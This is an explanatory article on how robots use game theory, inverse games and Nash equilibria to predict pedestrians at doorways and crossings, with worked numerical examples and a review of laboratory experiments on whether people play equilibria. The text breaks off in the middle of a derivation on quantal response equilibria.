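# Modelling people as Nash equilibrium players when a robot does not know their objectives

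## How a robot treats a person as a player in a game

When a robot and a person head for the same narrow doorway from opposite sides, only one of them fits through at a time, and neither can be sure what the other will do. One established way for the robot to handle this is game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose outcome depends on what several parties choose. The robot models the person as another player, who has an aim of their own and expects the robot to have one too. It then predicts that the two will reach a Nash equilibrium, a pair of plans in which neither side would gain by changing its own plan alone. The robot does not know the person's aims, so it has to guess them, usually from how the person has been moving. The guess may be wrong, and people may also not behave like such players, but even if both are true, the robot can still predict correctly who will go through the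 door first.

*Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games* (2025) includes the doorway among the common scenarios of social navigation, along with intersections, hallways and blind corners. In *A Protocol for Validating Social Navigation Policies* (2022), the robot waits outside if the person reaches the door first. This rule is less helpful when the two would arrive together, or when the robot is still five metres away and has to pick a speed now. The robot then needs to predict what the person will do, which depends partly on what the robot does.

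### The freezing robot problem

Most planners that account for people first forecast where each person will go, then search for the robot's best path through the forecast, as Engle, Zhitnikov and colleagues (2025) point out in *Effective Game-Theoretic Motion Planning via Nested Search*. Because the forecast is uncertain, in practice it is a region that the person might occupy, and the region widens with every further second. The robot avoids the whole region. With one walker in the room, this leaves plenty of space. In a busy lobby, the regions merge until they cover every route to the door, and the planner finds no path that it rates as safe. The robot then stops or makes a pointless detour, although a way through usually exists. Trautman and Krause (2010) set out to solve this "freezing robot problem" in *Unfreezing the robot*.

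Trautman and Krause argued that the freezing has little to do with the forecasts for individual people or the uncertainty in them. Suppose the robot knew the exact path that each person would take if the robot stayed put. At rush hour those paths would form a steady file through the doorway with no gap wide enough for the robot, and it would wait until the rush was over. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) also argues that perfect prediction of each individual does not solve the problem. People in the robot's position do get through, because others shorten a step or turn a shoulder once somebody moves towards the gap. Trautman and Krause call this joint collision avoidance. Forecasting each person separately leaves it out, because the forecast does not connect the robot's movement to the person's.

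So the robot needs a joint model of its own motion and the person's, but this argument does not show that the model has to be a game. *Real Time Crowd Navigation from First Principles of Probability Theory* (Trautman and Patel, 2020) uses a purely statistical model. It starts with a probability distribution over the robot's paths and another over each person's, lowers the probability of any combination in which two paths come too close, and has the robot take the first step of its path in the combination that is then most probable. The model does not represent people's goals or their reasoning about each other. A game also includes a reason for people's movement, because it assumes that they pursue their own aims. According to *Learning to Play Trajectory Games Against Opponents with Unknown Objectives* (Liu, Peters and Alonso-Mora, 2022), this assumption gives the model more structure and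 makes the inferred behaviour easier to interpret. But a game also requires some strong assumptions about people.

### Objectives, best responses and equilibria

An agent's objective is what it is trying to achieve, written as a cost to make small or a payoff to make large. Changing the sign turns one into the other. Peters, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2021), in *Inferring Objectives in Continuous Dynamic Games from Noise-Corrupted Partial State Observations*, give each of two vehicles, $i$ and $j$, a cost of this form:

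$$J^i=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(w^i_1\,d^i_t-w^i_2\log\|p^i_t-p^j_t\|^2+w^i_3(v^i_t)^2+w^i_4(\omega^i_t)^2+w^i_5(a^i_t)^2\Big)$$

Here $d$ is the squared distance to the goal, which counts only in the last few time steps, $p$ is position, $v$ is speed, $\omega$ is the rate of turning and $a$ is acceleration. Because of the logarithm, each halving of the gap between the two vehicles adds about $1.39\,w_2$ to the cost of that time step, whatever the starting gap. The weights are the objective parameters, which the robot does not know for the other agent. A large $w_1$ describes somebody in a hurry, and a large $w_2$ describes somebody who likes to keep their distance. In other models the unknown parameter is a goal position, a preferred speed or a target lane.

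A best response is the action that serves an agent's objective best, given what the others do. Writing $u^i$ for the agent's own actions, $u^{-i}$ for everybody else's and $\theta^i$ for the agent's objective parameters, the best response solves

$$\min_{u^i}\;J^i(u^i,u^{-i};\theta^i)$$

The robot's best response is to slow down and follow if the person is certain to walk through the door, and to go first if the person is certain to wait.

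A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, marked with stars, in which every agent best responds to the others at once. For every agent $i$ and every alternative $u^i$,

$$J^i(u^{i*},u^{-i*};\theta^i)\le J^i(u^i,u^{-i*};\theta^i)$$

At the doorway, "the person goes and the robot waits" passes this test, and so does the reverse. If both go, they collide, and either would have done better to wait. If both wait, either would have done better to go. (There is usually a further equilibrium in mixed strategies, in which each side chooses at random with fixed probabilities.)

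Real encounters unfold over seconds, and each movement changes the situation that both sides face. A dynamic game captures this with a state $x_t$, which holds everybody's position, heading and speed, and a rule for how the state changes:

$$x_{t+1}=f(x_t,u^1_t,\dots,u^N_t)$$

A strategy in such a game is either a sequence of turns and accelerations or a rule that gives an action for every situation. Rules are much harder to compute, so most planners use sequences. Most planners also check only small deviations, so the equilibria they find are local. In a local equilibrium, a person squeezing past the robot on its crowded side may gain nothing by shifting ten centimetres but a good deal by going round the other side. Engle and colleagues object that a local equilibrium need not correspond to any true equilibrium, and they search for plans that no agent could improve on with any deviation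 available to it.

### Solving for both plans at once

A robot in a game must predict and plan together, because a change in its plan may change its prediction of what the person will do. *Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations* (Jain, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats this coupling as the defining feature of the approach. One simple way to solve the game illustrates it. The robot guesses the person's path and computes its own best path in response. It then computes the person's best path given its own, and repeats both steps until neither path changes. If the process settles, each path is a best response to the other, which is what a Nash equilibrium means. A robot that predicts first and plans afterwards in effect stops after computing its own first path, so its plan doesn't account for how the person would respond to it.

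The robot uses the person's half of the solution as a prediction and its own half as a plan. Game theorists have long kept these uses apart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) distinguishes an equilibrium as a recommendation to players from an equilibrium as a description of what they will do. A robot's designer can make the robot follow the recommendation but can't make the person do so, so the prediction is correct only if the person already behaves that way.

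A moving person soon makes a robot's plan out of date, so robots usually rely on receding-horizon planning. The robot solves the game for the next few seconds, carries out only the first step, then solves the game again from the new positions, which take into account anything unexpected the person has done. At a doorway, though, one solution may have the robot going first and the next, a fraction of a second later, may have it waiting. To prevent this, *Homotopy-Guided Potential Games for Congestion-Aware Navigation* (Imran, Peters and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty for abrupt switches between one way round and another.

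### Working backwards from motion to objective

All of this needs the person's objective parameters. An inverse game recovers them from observed behaviour by assuming that the behaviour is an equilibrium. Peters and colleagues pose it as a maximum-likelihood problem. Given noisy observations $y$ of everybody's movement, find

$$\max_{\theta,\,x,\,u}\;p(y\mid x,u)\quad\text{such that }(x,u)\text{ is a Nash equilibrium of the game with parameters }\theta$$

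The method chooses the objective parameters whose equilibrium best matches the observed motion. If the sensor noise follows a bell curve, the best match has the smallest sum of squared gaps between observed and predicted positions.

Suppose the person at the doorway might be heading for the door or for a noticeboard beside it. For each goal, the robot solves the game to find the path the person would have taken over the last second or two, then measures how far the real path strays from it. The robot picks the goal with the smaller error. Practical algorithms search over a continuous range of goals, fast enough to run while the robot moves. From ten metres away, the predicted steps may be nearly the same for both goals, but the method still returns a single answer. Jain and colleagues regard this false confidence as a safety problem and instead estimate a probability distribution over the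 parameters.

Because the method assumes that the person plays an equilibrium strategy, it can attribute unusual movement only to an unusual objective.

### Four assumptions in one calculation

If the robot predicts that a person will walk straight through a door and slows down for her, she may still stop a metre short. She may be reading her phone and not responding to the robot at all. She may wrongly think the robot is in a hurry. She may know the robot's objective and be playing the other equilibrium, in which the robot goes first. Or she may be waiting for a friend, and the robot's cost function has no term for friends. Each explanation breaks a different assumption, but her movement is the same in each case, and an inverse game can only account for it by adjusting her weights.

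A person distracted by a phone violates the assumption that people best respond. People have limited foresight, computation and care, and economists call choice under such limits bounded rationality. Peters, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2020) write in *Inference-Based Strategy Alignment for General-Sum Differential Games* that real humans do not behave exactly according to equilibrium strategies, and they treat the difference as noise around the predicted motion. This is reasonable if the departures are small and have no pattern, but less so if people consistently depart from equilibrium in the same direction.

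Her mistake about the robot's hurry breaks the assumption that each side knows the other's objective. The inverse game drops this assumption for the robot, which has to estimate her objective, but keeps it for the person. The robot fits an equilibrium to her motion that assumes she already knows the robot's costs. Khan, Li and Fridovich-Keil (2025) say this is often unrealistic in *Level-2 Inverse Games for Inferring Agents' Estimates of Others' Objectives*. People have years of practice at guessing what other pedestrians want, but much less with delivery robots.

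Aumann and Brandenburger (1995) proved in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* that if every player is rational, knows their own payoffs and knows what the others will choose, then their choices form a Nash equilibrium. The players don't need to know each other's payoffs. But when a robot and a person meet at a doorway, neither announces a choice in advance, so each has to work out the other's choice from what the other seems to want.

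Even complete knowledge of everyone's objectives may not be enough, because a game can have several equilibria. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a simple example in which two players each earn 1 if their choices match and 0 if they do not. Both know the payoffs and can still fail to match. The process by which agents settle on one equilibrium is called equilibrium selection, and the robot's calculation assumes that it has already happened, with both sides on the same one. In a hallway, the equilibria are both passing on the left and both passing on the right. In the lane merge that Engle and colleagues examine, a car may slot in between two others or let them go by first. Their planner picks the equilibrium that minimises an overall cost set by its user, which works for a fleet of robots running the same software, but a pedestrian does not know that cost. In the 2020 work by Peters and colleagues,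 the robot instead watches the people, infers which equilibrium they are heading for, and adopts the same one.

The friend breaks the assumption that the true objective lies within the family of objectives the robot considers. An inverse game varies the numbers in a cost function whose form the designer has fixed. If the person cares about something that the form leaves out, the robot's objective will be misspecified whatever numbers it picks, and its best fit will distort the available weights to compensate. Peters and colleagues (2021) note that a neural network could replace the cost function to widen the family, though its parameters would be harder to interpret. A wider family also gives the robot more ways to explain the same few steps, which makes the true objective harder to identify.

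### The path and the choice

A robot may need to predict a person's exact path, such as their distance from the wall at each moment, or only the discrete outcome of the encounter, such as whether the person waits or passes, or passes on the left or right. Imran and colleagues make this distinction precise with homotopy classes. Two paths with the same endpoints belong to the same class if one can bend gradually into the other without cutting through an obstacle. Paths that pass a pillar on its left form one class and paths that pass it on its right form another, however close to the pillar they run. Who goes through a doorway first divides plans in much the same way once time is treated as a dimension, because no gradual change turns going first into going second without a collision.

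When a robot and a person meet at a door, predicting who will go first usually matters more than predicting the person's exact position. If the robot has the order right, placing the person twenty centimetres too far left does little harm, and the next round of planning corrects it. If it has the order wrong, both can end up in the doorway at the same time.

The person's choice is also easier to predict than her path when the robot's estimate of her objective is faulty. Her path shifts a little with every change in her weights, but her choice changes only when a weight crosses some threshold. Suppose she waits whenever her weight on keeping her distance is above 3. If the true weight is 5 and the robot estimates 10, it correctly predicts that she will wait, even though its estimate is twice the true value. If the true weight is 2.9 and the robot estimates 3.1, it wrongly predicts that she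 will wait, even though its estimate is much closer.

A correct prediction of the person's choice is therefore weak evidence that the robot has her objective right, and even weaker evidence that she was playing an equilibrium. She may let everybody through doors first out of habit. The conditions in Aumann and Brandenburger's theorem are sufficient for an equilibrium but not necessary, and players can reach one by accident while knowing very little.

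## A crossing game in numbers: when a wrong objective predicts the right choice

Working through the doorway example in numbers shows how wrong a robot can be about a person's objective and still predict the right choice. The person and the robot each either go or wait. Whoever waits loses $d$ seconds. Whoever goes loses nothing if the other waits. If both go, each loses $C$, which covers whatever happens next, from an awkward halt in the doorway to an injury. The calculations in this section are made up for illustration and don't come from an experiment.

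| Person's cost | Robot waits | Robot goes |
|---|---|---|
| Person goes | 0 | $C$ |
| Person waits | $d$ | $d$ |

The robot's costs have the same layout, though its $d$ and $C$ may differ from hers. Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, also measure the cost of a collision in seconds, as the time somebody would give up to avoid one. Game theorists call this kind of game chicken, after two drivers who speed towards each other until one swerves.

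Suppose $C$ is greater than $d$ for both sides. Each side then does better to wait if the other goes and to go if the other waits, so the doorway game has the same two equilibria as before, in which one side goes and the other waits. Both are pure, meaning that neither side chooses at random.

As long as the cost $C$ is greater than $d$, its exact size makes no difference here. If the true $C$ is 3 seconds and the robot assumes 1000, it finds the same two equilibria as a robot that knows the true value. Once both sides have settled on one of them, the error does not affect the robot's prediction.

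### The person's threshold

Before they settle, the person has to judge what the robot will do. Let $q$ be her estimate of the chance that it goes. Going then costs her $qC$ on average and waiting costs her $d$, so she goes if

$$q<\frac{d}{C}$$

This rule assumes only that she best responds to her own belief, which may be mistaken. The two sides need not be in equilibrium. With $d=2$, her threshold is 0.667 for a true $C$ of 3 and 0.002 for a modelled $C$ of 1000. The table gives her choice for several values of $C$ and four beliefs about the robot.

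| $C$ (with $d=2$) | Goes if $q$ is below | $q=0.9$ | $q=0.5$ | $q=0.1$ | $q=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | any value | goes | goes | goes | goes |
| 3 | 0.667 | waits | goes | goes | goes |
| 10 | 0.2 | waits | waits | goes | goes |
| 100 | 0.02 | waits | waits | waits | goes |
| 1000 | 0.002 | waits | waits | waits | waits |

When the robot is clearly coming through, at $q=0.9$, the true value of 3 and the modelled value of 1000 both lead her to wait. At $q=0.5$, she loses 1.5 seconds on average by going and 2 by waiting, so she goes. The robot calculates an average loss of 500 if she goes, so it expects her to wait. Its prediction is wrong for every $q$ between the two thresholds, even when it has almost stopped and she thinks there is only a 1 per cent chance that it will move. If the robot sets off because it expects her to wait, they meet in the doorway.

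The opposite error wastes time but hurts nobody. If her true $C$ is 1000 and the robot assumes 3, the robot will sometimes expect her to go when she is waiting, and both will stand still.

Here too, a smaller error can do more harm than a larger one. Using 1000 when the true value is 100 changes the prediction only for beliefs between 0.002 and 0.02. Using 3 when the true value is 2.5 changes it for beliefs between 0.667 and 0.8, a range about seven times as wide.

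How often the robot is wrong also depends on how often people hold each belief. Suppose that in 90 encounters out of 100 the robot drives steadily towards the door and the person's $q$ is above 0.667, and that in the other ten it hesitates and her $q$ is around one half. A robot that assumes 1000 predicts a wait every time. It is right 90 times, and in the other ten the person walks out in front of it. A tester would measure 90 per cent accuracy on these encounters and might conclude that the robot's model of what people want was correct.

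### When the person expects the robot to stop

Now let the true $C$ be 1. The person believes that if both go, the robot will brake in time and she will suffer a moment's fright at worst. She loses at most 1 second by going and 2 by waiting, so she goes whatever she expects the robot to do. "The robot goes and the person waits" is therefore no longer an equilibrium. As long as the robot's $C$ is greater than its $d$, the only equilibrium is the one in which the person goes and the robot waits.

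A robot that assumes any $C$ above 2 still treats both outcomes as equilibria, and it may choose the one in which it goes first. When her true $C$ was 3, driving steadily and visibly towards the door protected the robot from its error, but that no longer works because she will walk out anyway.

*Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016) describes the crosswalk as a game of chicken. Pedestrians usually give way today, even where they have the right of way, because they have more to lose in a collision and a driver might be drunk or distracted. An automated vehicle is neither, and it obeys the law, so Millard-Ball expects that pedestrians "can cross with impunity" if it has enough distance to brake. This is a thought experiment, but it shows why $C$ may depend on what kind of machine a person is facing.

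It may also change as people get used to the machine. In *The Formation of Trust in Autonomous Vehicles after Interacting with Robotaxis*, Chang, Yi and colleagues (2025) had 33 people cross a road without traffic lights for 20 minutes, as often as they safely could, among commercial robotaxis. Participants reported more trust in automated vehicles afterwards. The vehicles had always responded safely, even to careless crossings, and the researchers suggest that this is why people with riskier walking habits trusted them more. The study measured trust with a questionnaire, so it does not show whether anyone's willingness to step out changed. If it did, a robot's estimate of $C$ could be good enough in its first week on a street and wrong a month later.

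### Choosing at random

The game has a third equilibrium, in which both sides use mixed strategies. A person is willing to choose at random only if going and waiting cost her the same on average. Write $p$ for the probability that the person goes and $q$ for the probability that the robot goes, and mark each side's stakes with $P$ or $R$. Then

$$q\,C_P=d_P\;\Rightarrow\;q=\frac{d_P}{C_P},\qquad\qquad p\,C_R=d_R\;\Rightarrow\;p=\frac{d_R}{C_R}$$

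In the mixed equilibrium, how often each player goes depends only on the other player's losses. Suppose the robot loses 2 seconds by waiting and 20 in a collision. The person then goes one time in ten. Raising her own collision loss $C$ from 3 to 1000 doesn't change that, but it lowers the robot's frequency of going from 0.667 to 0.002.

This is a problem for anyone who wants to learn a person's objective by counting how often she yields. If she yields nine times in ten in this equilibrium, an observer can infer the robot's ratio of $d$ to $C$. The observer learns only that her own $C$ exceeds her $d$, because otherwise she would always go.

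The count does not rule out even very strange objectives. If a person enjoyed collisions and waiting, so that every cost in her table had the opposite sign, she would still be indifferent at the same $q$, and the same frequencies would still be an equilibrium. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this: a single fully mixed equilibrium fits exponentially many games, including games with opposite incentives. To tell this person from an ordinary one, an observer would have to see what each does when the robot becomes less likely to go. The ordinary person then goes more often and the other less often.

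People rarely decide at random whether to go first through a doorway, but a group of people with slightly different stakes can look as if they do. Suppose every walker has a $C$ of 3, and their waiting costs are spread evenly from 1.9 to 2.1 seconds, depending on how late each of them is. If the robot goes with probability 0.693, only the walkers who lose more than 2.08 seconds by waiting will go, which is about a tenth of them. Each walker has a definite reason for their choice, but the robot sees about one in ten going, apparently at random.

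The mixed equilibrium is also much more sensitive than the pure ones to errors in the robot's assumed objective. A robot that assumes a $C$ of 1000 would go with probability 0.002 to keep the person indifferent. If her true $C$ is 3, she is not indifferent and goes every time. A similar gap occurred with the vehicle that Soni and Fox tested, which assumed a crash cost of 100 seconds, while a cost of 3 seconds best fitted the pedestrians' behaviour. Whether how often people choose each action really depends on the other side's stakes is a separate question, which economists have tested in the laboratory with a game called matching pennies.

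### What a single wait reveals

An inverse game infers objectives from choices. If the person believes that the robot goes with probability $q$, her waiting implies that $C > d/q$, and her going implies that $C < d/q$. When the robot is sure to go, $q = 1$, so her waiting shows only that $C > d$. With $d=2$, $C$ could be 2.1 or a million.

More observations of the same kind don't help. Khan and colleagues point out that an inverse game can improve an estimate locally only if a small change in the parameter alters how likely the observed behaviour is. Here every $C$ above 2 predicts the same wait with the same certainty. After one encounter or ten thousand, an algorithm that starts from a guess of 1000 will still be at 1000 and one that starts from 3 will still be at 3, though both will have predicted every wait correctly.

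Varied encounters narrow the range of possible values for $C$. Suppose the person goes when $q$ is 0.5 and waits when $q$ is 0.6. Then $C$ is below 4 and above 3.33. But $q$ is her belief, so the robot has to guess that too. If she goes when her $q$ is 0.2 but the robot assumes it is 0.5, the robot will conclude that $C$ is below 4, when her choice shows only that it is below 10.

Occasional departures from her usual choice are also informative, but need careful interpretation. *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (Barbara, Poiani and colleagues, 2026) examines how many observations it takes to recover every set of payoffs that could explain two players' behaviour. Its simplest example has the same structure as the doorway. If the robot always goes and the person always waits, any $C$ of at least $d$ is possible. If she goes on even a tiny share of occasions, an exact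 equilibrium requires her to be indifferent, so $C$ must equal $d$. Stepping out once in ten thousand encounters would rule out 3, 1000 and every other value except 2. Barbara and colleagues prove that the number of encounters an observer needs to tell her from somebody who never steps out grows without limit as her steps become rarer. Recovering all the possible payoffs is therefore essentially impossible unless the observer can assume a minimum frequency for any action that a player uses at all.

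Another way out is to require only an approximate equilibrium, in which each player may do slightly worse than their best. Suppose the person may lose up to 0.05 seconds on average through imperfect choices, and she steps out in front of an oncoming robot once in a hundred times. Each time she does, she loses an extra $C-d$ seconds. With $d=2$, $0.01\,(C-2)$ can be at most 0.05, so $C$ can be at most 7. If she steps out once in a thousand times, $C$ can be as high as 52, and if she never does, the robot can't put an upper limit on $C$.

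*Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* (2022) calls this <!-- -->"the blessing of bounded rationality".

*Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* covers games in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds to it. A perfectly rational follower never picks an action that is always worse for them, so an observer cannot learn how much worse it is. A less careful follower sometimes picks it, and the observer can then estimate the difference. The estimate depends on a correct model of how the mistakes happen. If the person stepped out because she was looking the other way, the observer cannot learn anything about $C$ from her step.

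When a range of objectives fits the observed behaviour, the robot can keep the whole range. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) recommends this when the observed players have tried too few of their actions, and constructs a set that contains the possible true parameters with high probability. In the doorway example, if she had waited many times in front of an oncoming robot, the set would be every $C$ above 2. Her threshold could then lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so the robot could safely predict a wait only if it was sure that she was certain the robot was coming.

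Economists have the same difficulty with firms. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) discusses games in which two firms each decide whether to enter a market. If the market has room for only one, the theory predicts that one firm will enter but not which, so an economist cannot narrow down the firms' payoffs to single values. The doorway game has the same structure, with going in place of entering. If the person goes first in 70 encounters out of 100, she may be in more of a hurry than the robot, or the two may have a habit of letting people through.

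Some parts of a person's objective never affect her choices. Suppose she dislikes having robots drive past her as much as 5 extra seconds of delay, whether she goes or waits. Both entries in the right-hand column of her table, where the robot goes, rise by 5, and her best response stays the same in every situation. Piliouras and colleagues call games that differ only in this way strategically equivalent, and note that an outside observer cannot tell which of them people are playing. The difference would still matter to a designer who wanted a considerate robot.

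### When the hurry, the speed or the distance changes

A robot with a wrong estimate can keep predicting correctly as long as its encounters stay similar. Suppose it crosses the same campus path every day at a steady pace, so that people estimate $q$ at about 0.9. With a true $C$ of 3, they wait, and the robot predicts this correctly each time even though it assumes $C$ is 1000.

If a train is about to leave, people's $d$ rises from 2 seconds to 4. Since 4 is more than their $C$ of 3, they go even if they are certain that the robot is coming. Even if the robot uses the new $d$, its threshold only moves from 0.002 to 0.004, and it still predicts a wait. If the robot instead slows down in a crowd, where a bump would be trivial, people's $C$ falls from 3 to 1. If it comes into view from further away, with plenty of room to stop, their $q$ falls to 0.4. In all three situations people go and the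 robot predicts that they will wait, although its estimate is no worse than it was the day before.

Studies of road crossing show that a cost function can have the wrong form as well as the wrong numbers. In an online study with videos, Feng and colleagues (2024) asked 589 people in China whether they would cross in front of an approaching vehicle. According to *Wait or cross?* (2026), people were more inclined to wait when the vehicle was faster or closer, and more willing to cross when they trusted automated vehicles more. A model in which speed's only effect is to make a collision worse would correctly predict the effect of speed in this study.

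The same model fails if the time until the vehicle arrives is held constant instead. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026) reports that people accept a gap more often when the vehicle will take longer to arrive, and that for the same arrival time they generally accept it more often when the vehicle is faster. A car 4 seconds away is 33 metres off at 30 kilometres per hour and 56 metres off at 50, and the greater distance may look safer. If a designer tuned the penalty on speed using scenes with a fixed distance, the robot would wrongly predict that people accept gaps less often when the vehicle is faster in scenes with a fixed arrival time.

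The vehicle's movement also changes what people believe about it. In the same work, pedestrians facing a vehicle at a given speed started to cross earlier when it braked earlier and stopped further from the crosswalk. In the doorway game, early braking lowers $q$. A robot that assumes a very large $C$ will underestimate the effect of early braking, because it expects people to wait until they are almost certain that it has given way.

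### From two choices to a whole path

Real movement offers more than two options, but it can have thresholds of the same kind. Suppose the robot drives at a steady speed across the person's route, and she can pass in front of it or behind it. In front, she clears it by half a metre at her fastest comfortable pace. Behind, she loses 1 second, plus another second for every metre of gap $s$ that she leaves. Closeness costs her $w/s$, where $w$ is her weight on keeping her distance. Her costs are

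$$\text{in front: }\;\frac{w}{0.5}=2w\qquad\qquad\text{behind: }\;\min_s\Big(1+s+\frac{w}{s}\Big)=1+2\sqrt{w}$$

The best gap behind the robot is $s=\sqrt{w}$. The two costs are equal when $w$ is about 1.87, so she passes in front if the weight is lower and behind if it is higher.

If her true weight is 2.25 and the robot estimates 4, it correctly predicts that she will pass behind it, but it predicts a gap of 2 metres when she leaves 1.5. If her true weight is 1.8 and the robot estimates 1.9, it predicts that she will pass about 1.4 metres behind it, but she passes half a metre in front. Near the threshold, a tiny change in the objective moves her best path by almost two metres, because the paths in between are never her best choice.

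Her path can also reveal more than her choice to pass in front or behind. If she passes behind and leaves 1.5 metres, the formula gives a weight of exactly 2.25. If she passes in front, the gap is half a metre for every weight below 1.87, so the robot learns only that her weight is below 1.87. The exact value may be wrong if something the formula leaves out, such as a puddle, also affects her path.

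Engle and colleagues found jumps of this kind in full games between simulated vehicles. In their lane merge, one car must cross a second car's lane to reach a third car's lane. Each car's cost counts its time steps and adds a penalty for closeness, equal to a weight divided by the distance to the nearest other car. As they raised this weight and gave the merging car less priority, it went from merging aggressively between the other cars to merging normally, then to yielding before merging, and finally to an over-cautious version of that manoeuvre.

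The merge example changes both the closeness weight and the priority, though. The closeness weight is part of the cars' objectives, while the priority is part of the overall cost the planner uses to choose among equilibria. The example therefore does not show how wrong the objective alone could be before the manoeuvre changed. Other scenarios vary the two separately. At a four-way intersection with no closeness penalty, the first car crosses first if its priority is at least 0.5, and the second car crosses first if it is lower. Neither car's objective changes at 0.5, and both orders are equilibria throughout. When two cars on the same team follow each other around a racetrack and only the closeness weight varies, the rear car leaves a longer gap as the weight rises and stays behind.

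Engle and colleagues also tested what happens when cars know each other's objectives exactly but follow different equilibria of the same game. Most of the cases ended in collisions. Almost all of the scenarios still ended in a collision when the cars replanned at every step and each chose the equilibrium that suited it best.

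## People in laboratory games with known payoffs

When a robot mispredicts what someone will do at a doorway, it may have misjudged her objective or wrongly assumed that she plays an equilibrium, and one encounter rarely shows which. Laboratory experiments make these two errors easier to tell apart, because the experimenter sets the payoffs, shows them to the players and pays them real money accordingly. Players may still care about more than their own earnings, such as what the other player earns, but their objectives are much less uncertain than those of a stranger at a doorway.

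According to *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions* (Goeree and Holt, 2001), most game theorists at the time expected people to reach Nash equilibrium eventually under the right conditions. Mailath's (1998) survey, *Do People Play Nash Equilibrium?*, attributed departures from equilibrium mainly to people failing to use backward induction, which is working a game out from its last move to its first. Goeree and Holt found large departures even in games where both players move once and at the same time, so backward induction isn't needed.

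### Guessing two thirds of the average

In the number-guessing game, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the prize goes to whoever comes closest to a target, which is two thirds of the average. The average can't exceed 100, so the target can't exceed 66.7, and a higher guess makes no sense. If everybody sees this, the target can't exceed 44.4. Repeating this reasoning lowers the limit toward 0, so the only equilibrium is for everybody to guess 0.

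In *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, Nagel (1995) had groups of students each guess a number from 0 to 100, with the prize going to the guess closest to two thirds of the average. In equilibrium everyone guesses 0, but nobody did, and the first guesses averaged about 37. Many were near 33, which is two thirds of 50 and so the best guess if everyone else guesses at random. Others were near 22, the best guess if everyone else guesses 33. With an average of 37 the winning number is about 24, so a player who had worked out the equilibrium and guessed 0 would have lost. When Nagel changed the fraction to a half, the average first guess fell to about 27, although the equilibrium was still 0.

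### Matching pennies with one payoff changed

In the mixed equilibrium of the doorway game, how often the person goes depends only on the robot's losses, not on her own. Goeree and Holt tested this property with matching pennies, where one player wants their choices to match and the other wants them to differ. The row player picks Top or Bottom, and the column player picks Left or Right. Row earns 80 cents at Top-Left or Bottom-Right and 40 cents otherwise. Column earns 40 cents when Row earns 80, and 80 when Row earns 40. In the only equilibrium, each player chooses each option with probability one half.

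Goeree and Holt then changed only Row's payoff at Top-Left, to 320 cents in one version and 44 in another. Column's payoffs stayed the same, so in equilibrium Row must still choose Top half the time to keep Column indifferent, and only Column's frequencies should change. Fifty economics students at the University of Virginia played each version once, half in each role.

| Row's payoff at Top-Left | Top, equilibrium | Top, observed | Right, equilibrium | Right, observed |
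|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 50% | 48% | 50% | 52% |
| 320 | 50% | 96% | 87.5% | 84% |
| 44 | 50% | 8% | 9% | 20% |

The column players came fairly close to their equilibrium frequencies in every version. The row players followed their own payoffs, and Goeree and Holt conclude that the equilibrium works in the symmetric version only by coincidence. Risk aversion can't explain the row players' departure from equilibrium, because Column can earn only two amounts, so the point at which Column is indifferent doesn't depend on Column's attitude to risk.

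Yet most of these students were best responding to how the other side actually played. With 84 per cent of column players choosing Right, Top earned Row about 85 cents on average and Bottom about 74. With 96 per cent of row players choosing Top, Right earned Column about 78 cents and Left about 42. In all three versions, each side mostly chose the option that paid more on average, or the two options paid about the same. The result still wasn't an equilibrium, because if every column player had chosen Right, which was the best response to the row players' behaviour, the row players would have done better with Bottom.

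An inverse game would handle this badly. It assumes that 96 per cent Top is an equilibrium, so it has to find an objective for Column that fits. One does fit. If Column values each cent that Row earns at 0.14 of a cent of their own, Column is indifferent when Row chooses Top 96 per cent of the time. An observer might conclude that column players are mildly generous. The error shows up only in the version with 44 cents, where the same generosity predicts 47 per cent Top but only 8 per cent chose it.

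Goeree and Holt also ran two-move games in which the first player might doubt that the second would act sensibly. The first player chose between a safe payoff and a risky one. After a risky choice, the second player could cooperate, which was best for both, or punish, which left both worse off. When punishing was expensive for the second player, most first players took the risk. When it cost the second player only 2 cents, most played safe. Goeree and Holt then multiplied the payoffs by five but kept the cost of punishing at 2 cents, and the first player played safe in 80 per cent of pairs. That outcome is also a Nash equilibrium, though it depends on the threat of a punishment that a second player who cared only about money would never carry out. A pedestrian who won't step in front of a car that would certainly brake may be reasoning in a similar way.

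### Two rival models: careless players and short-sighted ones

Economists have two main ways to explain such results without giving up on the idea that people respond to payoffs. One is the quantal response equilibrium, which McKelvey and Palfrey (1995) introduced in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*. Players choose better actions more often but not always, and they expect the others to be equally fallible. In the usual version, a player with two actions, A and B, chooses A with probability

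$$P(A)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda\,[U(A)-U(B)]}}$$

where $U$ is the average payoff of an action and $\lambda$ measures how careful the player is. At $\lambda=0$ the player tosses a coin, and as $\lambda$ grows the choice approaches a best response. Take the person at the doorway with a waiting cost of 2 seconds and a collision cost of 3, and let $\lambda$ be 2 per second. If she thinks the robot is 90 per cent likely to go, going costs her 2.7 seconds on average and waiting costs 2, so she goes with probability $1/(1+e^{1.4})$, or about one time in five. If the collision cost were 10, she would go less than once in a hundred thousand times. The model makes expensive mistakes rare and cheap ones common.

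For an equilibrium, each side's beliefs must match how often the other side really chooses each action, mistakes included. In the 320-cent game, write $p$ for the share of row players choosing Top and $r$ for the share of column players choosing Left. Then both of these have to hold:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda(320r-40)}},\qquad r=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda(40-80p)}}$$

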